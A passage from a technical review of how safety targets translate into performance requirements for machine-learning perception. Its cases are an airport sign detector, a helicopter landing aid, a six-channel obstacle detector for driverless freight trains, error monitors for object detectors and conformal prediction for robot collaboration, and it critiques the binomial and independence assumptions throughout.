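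The main changes on IEC's list concern radiation from sensors, security vulnerabilities and the use of models, not machine learning. But the draft makes the 2023 document on algorithms, which has a separate flowchart for algorithms based on training data, a normative reference. The draft also omits the note that excluded pure software from the definition of "failure", which removes one obstacle to treating a network's misses as failures. It keeps a table of minimum decision probabilities at high demand rates, so manufacturers will probably still have to state a probability per demand when the hourly limit comes from a performance level.

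## An airport sign detector: from a safety target to a required recall

Kurzidem and colleagues started with a measured miss rate and looked for a number of frames that would make it acceptable. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of KBR, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, instead starts with the failure probability that aviation guidance allows and calculates the recall a network must reach. His example is a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when they approach a No Entry sign, for instance at the wrong end of a one-way taxiway.

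Civil aviation sets numerical limits on hardware failure. Software instead gets a development assurance level (DAL), from A (the strictest) to E, which determines how rigorous its development must be. Both the limits and the levels depend on how severe the consequences of a failure could be. Pai expects regulators to require numerical limits for learned components too, although failures of these components are systematic.

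### From flight hours to sign encounters

A forward-facing camera feeds images to the network, which checks each one for a No Entry sign. Conventional software combines the results from several images, and a controller then sends the alert. The pilots also watch for signs, so the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Its failure therefore counts as minor, and guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration allows minor failures an average probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

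A fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes, which include the cockpit display, other hardware, and the sign detector. Aviation practice keeps software errors out of such trees. Pai follows it for the conventional software but includes the network's misses, because the images arrive at random and a miss therefore has a probability. The tree allows missed signs 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight lasts four hours, so this is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the total. The aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, which gives

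$$\frac{4 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per flight}}{2 \text{ signs per flight}} = 2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per sign}.$$

Pai states this result per taxi operation and sometimes per flight, but the division gives a limit per sign. The limits per taxi operation and per sign are the same if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back. Each encounter with a sign is then one demand, and the detector's permitted probability of failure on demand is 2 × 10⁻⁴. At an airport where aircraft pass six such signs per flight, the limit would be 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per sign.

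The system and most of these numbers come from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues' *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). According to Pai, they wrongly treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A loss means the equipment is out of service, but an alert can be missing even when all the equipment works and passes its self-tests.

### Twelve images, six detections

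The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. It rolls 46 m during the three seconds that the pilot needs to react, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. The system has to detect signs up to 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to process images of the sign while the aircraft still has room to stop. The design uses twelve images per encounter, which fits a rate of about ten a second. With half the braking force, reaction and braking would take 86 m, leaving no time to process images.

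The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Each detection needs a correct box and label, and anything else is a miss. An encounter therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If $p$ is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i} (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

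For $p = 0.1$, the largest term is for exactly seven misses. There are 792 ways to choose seven images out of twelve, so this term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other terms bring the sum to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. For $p = 0.124$, the sum is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the limit.

The permitted miss rate depends strongly on how many detections the software demands:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image | Lowest recall per image |
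|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.172 | 0.828 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.876 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

The first row, like the nine-frame rule for the robot arm, requires only one detection. It would allow a network with very low recall, but it would also cause more false alarms. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 1% of images, again independently, 11% of all twelve-image windows would contain at least one false detection, while fewer than one in a billion would contain six or more.

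Pai considers thresholds from five to seven and chooses six. He then sets the permitted miss rate at 0.1 instead of 0.124, so the network must have a recall of at least 0.9 in test. By his account, Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, a simpler approximation, and arrived at five detections with a miss rate of up to 0.19. Under the binomial formula, that combination fails in 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, twice the limit.

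Another of Pai's requirements is harder to reconcile with the rest. It limits the share of misses in any one encounter to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, which allows at most two misses out of twelve. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and independent misses would exceed this limit in about one encounter in nine, even though the software still confirms signs with up to six misses.

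### The margin and the size of the test

The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for the difference between test results and performance in service. A network that scores 0.1 on a finite test may really have a higher miss rate. Pai uses half of the gap, 0.012, as the permitted error of the test, and calculates how many samples keep the error within it. Hoeffding's inequality states that for $\eta$ independent samples, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

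$$\delta = 2e^{-2\eta\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.012$ and $\delta = 10^{-3}$, this gives 26,393 samples. If the network's measured miss rate on them is 0.1, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112, which corresponds to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter under the binomial model, half the limit. Pai picks $\delta$ to match the order of magnitude of the safety target, but there is no obvious reason to link the two, since $\delta$ bounds the probability that the measured miss rate is off by more than $\epsilon$, not how often the detector fails.

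Hoeffding's inequality holds for every miss rate, including 0.5, where a measured rate varies most, so Pai calls the sample size pessimistic and suggests a normal approximation as one alternative. With that approximation, only about 6,800 samples are needed for the same error and confidence at a miss rate near 0.1.

A tester could instead check the target directly by counting encounters in which the software fails to confirm the sign. Showing a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure. At two signs per flight, ten aircraft that each make two flights a day would need about a year to encounter that many signs. Even a detector with a true failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would have a 47% chance of passing this test.

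The inequality behind the per-image test requires independent samples, but the twelve images from each encounter are taken within 1.2 seconds and show the same sign in the same light. Counting all twelve, the required 26,393 images would come from only 2,200 encounters. Counting one per encounter, the test needs 26,393 encounters. That is more than the direct test needs at its lower confidence level, but at the 99.9% confidence of Pai's test, the direct test would need about 34,500. The normal approximation would still require many fewer encounters, but both versions of the per-image test establish only the average recall per image. Calculating failures per encounter from that average requires the binomial formula, which assumes that misses within an encounter are independent.

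### When misses come together

Suppose that 1% of encounters are very hard for the network, perhaps because low sun shines into the camera, and that it misses the sign in 90% of those images. In the other 99% of encounters its miss rate is about 0.092. The average is

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.092 \approx 0.1,$$

so recall per image is still 0.9, and the network meets the requirement. Within each kind of encounter the misses are independent and the binomial formula applies. The software fails to confirm the sign in nearly every hard encounter and in about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the others. The probability of failure on demand is therefore about 0.01, fifty times the limit.

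Milder differences between encounters also matter. Each detector in this table has a recall of 0.9 per image:

| How the misses fall | Failures per encounter | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 0.1 in every encounter | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| 0.3 in a tenth of encounters, 0.078 in the rest | 0.0039 | 19 times |
| 0.9 in 1% of encounters, 0.092 in the rest | 0.010 | 50 times |
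| Every image in a tenth of encounters, none in the rest | 0.1 | 500 times |

The second row could describe a network whose recall drops to 0.7 in rain, at an airport where it rains a tenth of the time. That would be quite ordinary, but the system would still fall far short of the target.

A general limit needs no assumption about dependence. A failed encounter contains at least seven misses, and the average number of misses per encounter is $12p$. If $q$ is the share of encounters that fail, then

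$$7q \le 12p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le \frac{12p}{7}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this allows up to 17% of encounters to fail. To guarantee a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter from recall alone, the network would need a miss rate below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, or a recall of 0.99988. The independence assumption lowers the required recall to 0.876.

The same assumption makes stricter targets look easy to meet. If the limit were a hundred times lower, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, the binomial formula would raise the required recall only from 0.876 to about 0.938. Testing that limit directly would take around 1.5 million encounters.

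Testers need much less data to look for dependence than to prove the target. They can record complete encounters and count the misses in each. If misses are independent and $p$ is 0.1, about 28% of encounters have no misses and only one in 20,000 has seven or more. If 1% of encounters are hard, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Under independence the chance would be only 1.5%, so a single failure would be strong evidence against the binomial model.

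### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated. They come one after another from the same camera, and the network always produces the same output for the same image, so its outputs are not independent. He gives two reasons for using the binomial model anyway.

One is that random behaviour lies between two extremes, a network that always finds the sign and one that never does. He concludes that requirements calculated from random behaviour are the minimum needed, and that any network verified to meet them will also meet the safety target. But the network with 1% hard encounters also lies between these extremes and has the required recall, yet it fails fifty times as often as the target allows.

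A recall of 0.9 is not strictly a minimum either. If a network always missed the sign in the five most distant images and always found it in the other seven, its recall would be only 0.58, yet the software would confirm every sign. This pattern is exaggerated, but distant signs are smaller in the image and probably harder to detect. The binomial model also requires a miss to be equally likely in all twelve images, which is not the case if distant signs are harder to detect.

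Pai's other reason is that he uses the model only to set requirements. Whoever verifies the system must test it on realistic, correlated data, without relying on the binomial formula again. This is a much better argument, because his list of requirements begins with the target, a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ of failing to confirm a sign. The network with the hard encounters would meet the recall requirement but fail this one. But the tester then needs evidence about complete encounters, so the recall requirement does not remove the need for the 15,000 encounters. It is still useful as an early check during development, because if recall is far below 0.9, the designers have a good reason to improve the network or change the confirmation rule.

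Pai defends the fault tree in a similar way. Recommended practice is to include only hardware failures, but the mathematics works for any event with a probability. He also uses the tree to specify the system, not to verify it. He considers the detector's target conservative because the system has a single channel. In a redundant design, each part could have a higher failure probability.

### What the derivation leaves out

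The calculation assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data, and a scene without other signs or objects that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. It covers only encounters with a No Entry sign, so it excludes false alarms. Pai says that leaving out false positives and wrong classifications makes the requirements too optimistic, and he suggests a model with more than two outcomes per image as a next step.

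He also leaves out robustness, meaning how well the network copes with abnormal inputs such as a disturbed image. He proposes dividing the permitted miss rate of 0.124 into one part for abnormal inputs and another for ordinary images the network has not seen before. For example, if 0.03 were allotted to abnormal inputs, 0.094 would remain for ordinary images, and a measured miss rate of 0.1 on those images would be too high.

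The miss rate must also stay constant throughout the period the target covers, so Pai asks for a careful description of the operating conditions and how often each occurs. He leaves full validation of the method to future work.

### A helicopter thesis that sets the formula aside

In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, Dalla Corte (2026) faces the same problem for a network that helps a helicopter align with a runway. This network outputs a number, so he measures how often its error exceeds a safety threshold. This "exceedance rate" corresponds to a detector's false-negative rate.

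Dalla Corte shows how to convert this rate into failures per flight hour. If a failure requires at least $m$ excessive errors within a time window, he calculates the probability for one window with the same binomial formula that Pai uses, then multiplies it by the number of outputs per hour. This suits a function that works continuously, but it would greatly overestimate the sign detector's failure rate. At ten images a second there are 36,000 outputs an hour, and multiplying by 5 × 10⁻⁵ would give 1.8 failures an hour. The aircraft meets a No Entry sign only twice in four hours, so the correct rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour.

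Dalla Corte keeps the conversion out of his main process because it rests on strong assumptions, including independent events. He lists correlation between consecutive errors as a separate source of uncertainty and calls for an analysis of it. In place of the conversion, he sets limits on the exceedance rate by severity:

| Severity of a failure | Limit over the whole test set | Limit in critical groups |
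|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% | 15% |
| Major | 5% | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% | 1.5% |

The developer must also subtract a margin from the overall limits to allow for worse performance in service. For minor failures the limit equals Pai's miss rate of 0.1, but Dalla Corte does not derive his values from a failure probability. He describes them as ambitious yet achievable, and expects monitors, fallback functions and human oversight to reduce the remaining risk. Without such measures, an error rate of 1% per output would be unacceptable where a failure could be catastrophic.

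The limit for critical groups addresses the weakness in a single average. Developers divide the operating conditions into groups before they choose a model, for example by time of day and visibility. They may then treat the fifth of groups with the highest exceedance rates as critical. If the model exceeds the limit in a critical group, they must improve it or exclude those conditions from use. For the sign detector, a limit of 15% would reject a network that misses 90% of images in low sun, if low sun is one of the groups. If the network missed exactly 15% of images in a group, and the misses were independent, it would fail in 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters there. That is over three times the target, but tolerable if the group is small and the detector does better elsewhere.

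### Aviation guidance in 2025 and 2026

Pai wrote that the available guidance, including a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), did not explain how to derive performance requirements from a safety target. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or collaborates with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual branches of aviation.

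Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework initially limits how critical AI systems may be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related ones. Pai's derivation likewise assumes a network that stops learning before it enters service.

The industry is writing a matching standard, which the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324 and the American body SAE International calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. In an August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) described the standard as a development assurance process focused on learning. Its first issue covers only networks up to DAL C that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

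A pilot alert of minor severity fits within that scope, but a more autonomous version might not. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which develops a related detector to DAL C, notes that a version that helps control the aircraft autonomously could need DAL B or A. Pai reports that parts of his work have informed the committees responsible for the standard. The work programme on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page includes a report with supporting information for ED-324, due by 30 June 2027, and a separate report on use cases.

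## Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains: two channels and shared misses

Pai's sign detector has a single channel, and he remarked that each part of a redundant design could have a higher failure probability. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) bases its risk assessment on this idea. It combines six camera channels that each miss one obstacle in 25, and calculates that all six will miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion hours. The calculation multiplies the channels' miss probabilities, which is correct only if the channels miss independently.

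Grade of Automation 4 (GoA 4) is the highest grade, in which a train runs with no driver or other staff on board. Some metros have run this way for decades on closed tracks. A freight train on the open network has to detect people, vehicles and fallen objects.

### The hazard and the six channels

The hazard is that the detection system reports "no obstacle" when there is one. Gleirscher and colleagues tolerate this at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. They took the figure from an earlier analysis, which argued that a freight train endangers fewer people in a collision than a passenger train. The 2023 railway standards had no limit for driverless trains, so the team had to guess what a later edition might require. They restricted the system to 120 km/h because nobody had published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

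They assume two demands a day, each of them an obstacle or a degraded image. The permitted miss probability per demand is therefore

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{2/24} = 1.2 \times 10^{-6}.$$

According to the reports they cite, no image classifier of the time missed less than 2%.

The proposed module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a trained network and the other uses conventional image processing without learning. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The train carries three such modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track, so any one of the six channels can stop it.

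To calculate the hazard rate, the team modelled one processing cycle as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step between them. Sensing, classification, communication and voting can each go wrong. In the results, faults in the sensors and the voter hardly matter, and a module's failure probability is simply the product of its channels' miss probabilities. With 4% per channel, this gives:

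| Design | Miss probability per demand | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Limit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

(The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, which does not follow from its own inputs. A longer technical report by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, corrects this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The result for three modules is the same in both.)

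The 4% is an assumption. The longer report also gives an example value for the network, 5% per processing cycle at ten cycles a second, which railway experts found plausible. Using a per-cycle figure as the miss probability per demand is pessimistic if a later detection would still be in time. However, a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 800 m to stop from 120 km/h. An obstacle at that distance covers few pixels, so the miss rate there may well be higher than 4%.

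The hazard calculation leaves out the design's false alarms. Six channels at ten cycles a second make about 5.2 million decisions a day. If one false alarm is enough to brake the train, each channel may raise at most one per 5.2 million cycles to keep unnecessary stops to one a day. Peleska and colleagues would prefer a two-out-of-three vote among the modules once the channels have improved. But two modules that miss together could then outvote the third, and with a 4% miss rate per channel the hazard rate would be 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This vote would meet the limit only if each channel's miss rate were no more than about 2.5%.

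### Estimating the probability of an undiscovered error

For a real system, the 4% would have to come from tests. The obvious method is to count how many obstacles the network misses, but this takes a great many images when the probability is small. Gleirscher and colleagues quote an estimate of 10¹³ images for a probability of 10⁻¹². They propose a test that uses the internal structure of the network instead:

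1. The testers sort all images that the network classifies as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without any change in the network's output on the way.
2. They draw images at random from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every known class has come up at least once.
3. They repeat this many times, and so estimate how common each class is and how many draws a complete set takes.
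4. They suppose that one more class exists, made up of obstacles that the network classifies as clear track, and calculate how many draws would very probably produce every class including this one.
5. They extend the test to that number. If the extra class does not appear, they conclude, at the chosen level of confidence, that the list is complete. If many images fit no class, they retrain the network and start again.

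For the conventional channel, a class consists of the images that take the same path through the program. The longer report adds the probability of the undiscovered class to the estimated probability of the network's other errors, to keep the total conservative.

Mathematicians know steps 2 to 4 as the coupon collector's problem: how many packets does somebody have to buy to get every picture in a set? If class $i$ has probability $p_i$ and there are $\ell$ classes, the expected number of draws is

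$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(1-e^{-p_i x}\right)\right) dx.$$

With 100 equally common classes, this comes to about 519 images. If there is also an undiscovered class that accounts for one obstacle in 1,000, a complete set takes about 1,120 images on average. An average is not enough for a safety argument, though. The test needs 2,995 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one from such a class.

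That is exactly the number a failure-free recall test needs for the same limit. The other 100 classes do not affect this number, so sorting the images cannot make the test shorter. An image from the undiscovered class would also count as a miss in an ordinary recall test. Sorting does add evidence that the test has exercised everything the network learned to recognise, which Peleska and colleagues give as a reason for examining the network's structure. For instance, it could reveal that 3,000 test images included none from a tenth of the classes.

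The result depends mainly on the database. The draws have to be independent, and the database has to contain obstacles in roughly the proportions in which trains meet them. If it has no picture of a fallen overhead-line mast, no number of draws will produce one, and the list will still pass the test for completeness. Peleska and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no public image database of railway obstacles existed yet. They tried the sorting method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, and left railway images for later.

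### Why shared misses matter so much

For any two channels A and B,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses}).$$

The last factor equals B's ordinary miss probability only if B misses no more often than usual when A has missed.

If channels A and B each miss 1,000 obstacles in 100,000 demands, or 1%, and their misses are independent, B misses 1% of the obstacles that A misses. Both then miss the same obstacle on 10 demands, a probability of 10⁻⁴. If instead a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as low sun shining into both cameras, both channels miss those 100 obstacles. The remaining 900 misses of each channel coincide by chance about eight times, which brings the total to about 108, or a probability of about 10⁻³. Adding the second channel therefore reduces the number of missed obstacles by a factor of about nine, rather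 than the factor of a hundred expected from independent misses.

Misses can also coincide without a cause that defeats both channels outright. Suppose that each channel misses 0.5% of obstacles in clear air and 10.5% in light fog, and that one demand in twenty comes in light fog. Each channel still misses 1% overall. Let the misses be completely independent within either kind of weather. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.95 \times 0.005^2 + 0.05 \times 0.105^2 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{-4},$$

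almost six times the product of the two averages. In general, if $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the channels' miss probabilities under given conditions, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ their averages over all conditions, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(m_A, m_B).$$

The covariance is positive when both channels tend to miss obstacles in the same conditions, as two cameras usually will. It can be near zero or negative for a camera and a radar, because fog affects radar much less. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest using radar and laser scanners to reduce the hazard rate further, but these sensors would probably be more useful for protecting against shared misses.

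The train is far more sensitive to shared misses than the two-channel example. Let $\beta$ be the share of each channel's misses that all six channels have in common. The hazard rate is then roughly

$$\frac{2}{24}\left(0.04\,\beta + 4.1\times 10^{-9}\right) \text{ per hour.}$$

| Share of misses common to all six | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 33,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
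| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The system stays within the limit only if no more than one in 33,000 of a channel's misses is common to all six. If one in ten is shared, the complete system does worse than the figure calculated for a single module. The case for meeting the limit therefore depends almost entirely on how well the team can show that the misses are independent.

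### What the independence test can show

Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the two channels' hardware fails independently because the cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies are separate. For the image processing, they propose a statistical test. An explanation method marks the pixels that were essential to a channel's answer, which gives a grid of zeros and ones for each channel and image. A χ² test then checks whether the two channels' grids are related by comparing how often values occur together with how often they would by chance. If the grids are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, they infer that the channels also miss obstacles independently and multiply the two miss probabilities.

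This inference does not hold, because two channels can have different essential pixels and still miss the same car. One might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its roofline, yet both would miss it in the same fog. The test may also reject good designs. When a car is on the left of the picture, two working detectors should both rely on pixels on the left, so their grids will be related because both detectors work. And if the χ² test finds no relation, the sample may simply have been too small to reveal one.

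Counting the misses themselves would be more direct. Over 10,000 demands, two channels that each miss 1% should miss together about once if they are independent, and about eleven times if a tenth of their misses have a common cause. Four or more joint misses would be good evidence of dependence, since independent channels would produce that many in only 2% of such tests. A test of this size can reveal a dependent pair of channels, but it is too small to establish the independence that the train needs. Showing that all six channels miss together in fewer than 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of demands takes about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. One train that meets two obstacles a day would need more than 3,000 years.

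The team deals with thick fog separately. They expect a camera to detect that successive images are identical and show no discernible shapes, or that snow or a sandstorm has turned the picture into noise. At least one of a module's two channels should then raise a fault, and the train makes an emergency stop. They claim independence only for images without such a fault. This is reasonable for thick fog, but light fog can leave the nearest 200 m of track clearly visible and hide an obstacle at 800 m. The image then has plenty of shapes, no channel raises a fault, and all six may miss the obstacle.

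The argument for the mixed design is stronger for unfamiliar objects. The conventional channel does not learn from examples, so it may react to an object missing from the training data, for instance because the object interrupts the line of the rails. Gleirscher and colleagues also allow two differently trained networks instead, but this design is weaker if both networks learned from similar pictures. Either design can be tested only on objects in the database, so the test does not measure how the channels respond to an object that nobody thought to include.

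EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, is also a formal obstacle because it accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. The team would therefore draw on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, to certify the detector, since that standard allows the failure model to include errors left over from training.

### A monitor as the second channel

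A second channel does not have to find obstacles itself. It can watch the detector and raise an alarm when the detector has probably missed something. If every alarm leads to a safe response in time, and $o$ is the probability that the monitor overlooks a miss, then

$$\mathrm{PFD} = (1-R) \times o.$$

If a detector misses 1% of demands and a monitor overlooks a tenth of those misses, the combined probability of failure on demand is 10⁻³. The factor $o$, the fraction of the detector's misses that the monitor overlooks, is a conditional probability, like the last factor in the formula for channels A and B. Testers have to measure it on demands that the detector missed, because a monitor that works well on average may still fail on those.

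Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built such a monitor for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled images. Small additional networks turn each set of signals into 64 numbers, which define a direction in a 64-dimensional space. The monitor accepts the image if the two directions nearly agree and rejects it if they diverge. Two random directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the monitor should reject an input for which neither network produces meaningful signals.

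The team trained the monitor on about 58,000 images from COCO, a public image collection. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person in it. They set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of the safe images, and kept the same threshold for images taken in rain, snow and fog.

| Test images | Recall without monitor | Recall in accepted images | Misses overlooked, at most |
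|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 33% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 78% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other two. Of every 1,000 people in the COCO images, the detector finds 643 and misses 357. In the images the monitor accepts, the detector finds 84.5% of the people. If all 643 people it finds are in accepted images, those images contain 761 people, 118 of whom the detector missed. The monitor therefore overlooks at most 118 of the 357 misses, or 33%. The share is lower if the monitor also rejected images of people the detector had found.

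On COCO the monitor thus cuts the share of people who go unnoticed from 36% to 12% or less. The other methods compared, most of which detect unusual images, raised recall to at most 69.1%. In bad weather the improvement is much smaller, and the results do not show whether the monitor catches even a quarter of the misses. The monitor receives the same picture as the detector, so it has the same problem as two cameras in light fog.

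In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim a recall of 85% on unfamiliar kinds of image too, but their results show an average of 34.2% over six such kinds, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. Four of the six are cartoons, sketches, paintings and tattoos, which matter little to a safety function, so the bad-weather result is more relevant.

None of these figures is a PFD, because each trial is one person in a single photograph. In continuous use at ten images a second, rejecting 5% of the safe images would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a train cannot brake each time. The designers could require several rejections in a row before braking, but this would use up stopping distance and give the monitor more opportunities to overlook a miss.

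### Evaluating a monitor

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) survey the research on such monitors in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Much of this research is on monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data, which researchers test by mixing in pictures from another collection or adding artificial noise. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches the detector's actual errors, because some unusual images are harmless and the detector also fails on some ordinary ones. In an earlier benchmark by members of the same group, most monitors that look for unusual inputs did badly by this standard, raising many false alarms and missing many errors.

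In the survey, a true positive is an invalid input that the monitor rejects, so the monitor's recall is the share of invalid inputs it rejects. If each input is one demand and "invalid" means that the detector missed, this recall is $1-o$. The survey also lists accuracy, which can mislead when errors are rare. If a detector misses 1% of demands, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 99% and an $o$ of 1.

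The survey describes several ways of catching errors, which differ in how much they share with the detector. One checks whether an object flickers, appearing and disappearing in successive images. This can reveal an obstacle missed in occasional images, but not one that the detector never finds. Another compares the output with that of a second camera or a laser scanner. The survey rates this kind of check as very powerful for locating objects, and with a laser scanner the monitor no longer depends on camera images alone.

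Ferreira and colleagues also want testers to evaluate the monitor inside the complete system. They cite a study in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. In simulation, testers can run the same scenario with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. One team did this for a taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network, and its monitors prevented every runway departure in the test set. The survey also describes a proposal for three measures: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. Residual hazard is the closest to the PFD of the detector and monitor together. There was no common benchmark for comparing monitors, and Ferreira and colleagues consider the effect of perception errors on whole-system safety an unsolved problem.

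Most of the studies in the survey do not examine what the system does after the alarm. The usual responses are to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. A driver may not react fast enough, and braking hard on a motorway can cause a collision. A GoA 4 freight train has no driver to take over, so its monitor would have to rely on the emergency stop. An alarm raised when the obstacle is already within the stopping distance would count as a miss.

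## Camera-based motion prediction around a robot: from a miss to a dangerous failure

The freight-train calculation counts every missed obstacle as a dangerous failure. This would be far too strict beside a robot arm, since a camera system can misjudge the elbow position of someone who is standing three metres away. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) estimate how often such an error leads to contact with the robot. Their system predicts where a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and puts a region around each one. A miss occurs when a joint leaves its region.

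### A region with a known chance of being wrong

In the main test, two cameras supply 25 images a second. A network locates 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is, and the software combines both views into 3D positions. A second network takes the last 50 poses, or two seconds of movement, and predicts the next ten. Even with exact past positions as input, its predictions for 0.4 seconds ahead are off by 69 mm on average.

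The team uses *conformal prediction* to set the size of the regions from errors on recordings not used in training. Suppose there are 999 such errors, sorted from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th. A region whose radius equals the 990th error will therefore contain the true position 99% of the time. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that this result is exact for a finite sample and requires only *exchangeability*, which means that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities.

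Thumm and colleagues first divide each error by the uncertainty that the network predicted for that joint:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert p - \hat p \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}},$$

where $p$ is the true position, $\hat p$ the predicted one, and $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ the predicted variance in the least certain direction. They take a high percentile $\alpha$ of these scores, separately for each joint and each future time, and draw a sphere of radius $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$ around the prediction. If $\alpha$ is 6 and the network puts its uncertainty at 3 cm, the radius is 18 cm. If the uncertainty doubles because a hand is moving fast, the radius doubles too.

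The team calibrates at 99.99%, which by the ranking argument requires at least 9,999 errors. With exactly 9,999, the limit is the largest error in the set. On the test data, joints left their spheres in 1.6 of every 10,000 cases, more than the 1 in 10,000 that the calibration should allow. This shortfall is not surprising, because data on human poses and body shapes are not fully exchangeable, as Zhang and Carlone (2025) note in *CUPS*.

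Like recall, the 99.99% coverage is an average, so it could be much lower for people who stoop. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports a proof that no method can guarantee the coverage for each individual input if the data may follow any continuous distribution.

### How the controller decides whether to stop

The spheres go to a robot controller called SARA shield, which *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. In each control cycle, the controller plans one more step of the intended movement, followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It then calculates the space the arm would pass through before stopping and the space the person could occupy in the same time. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the step.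 If they do, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed the check.

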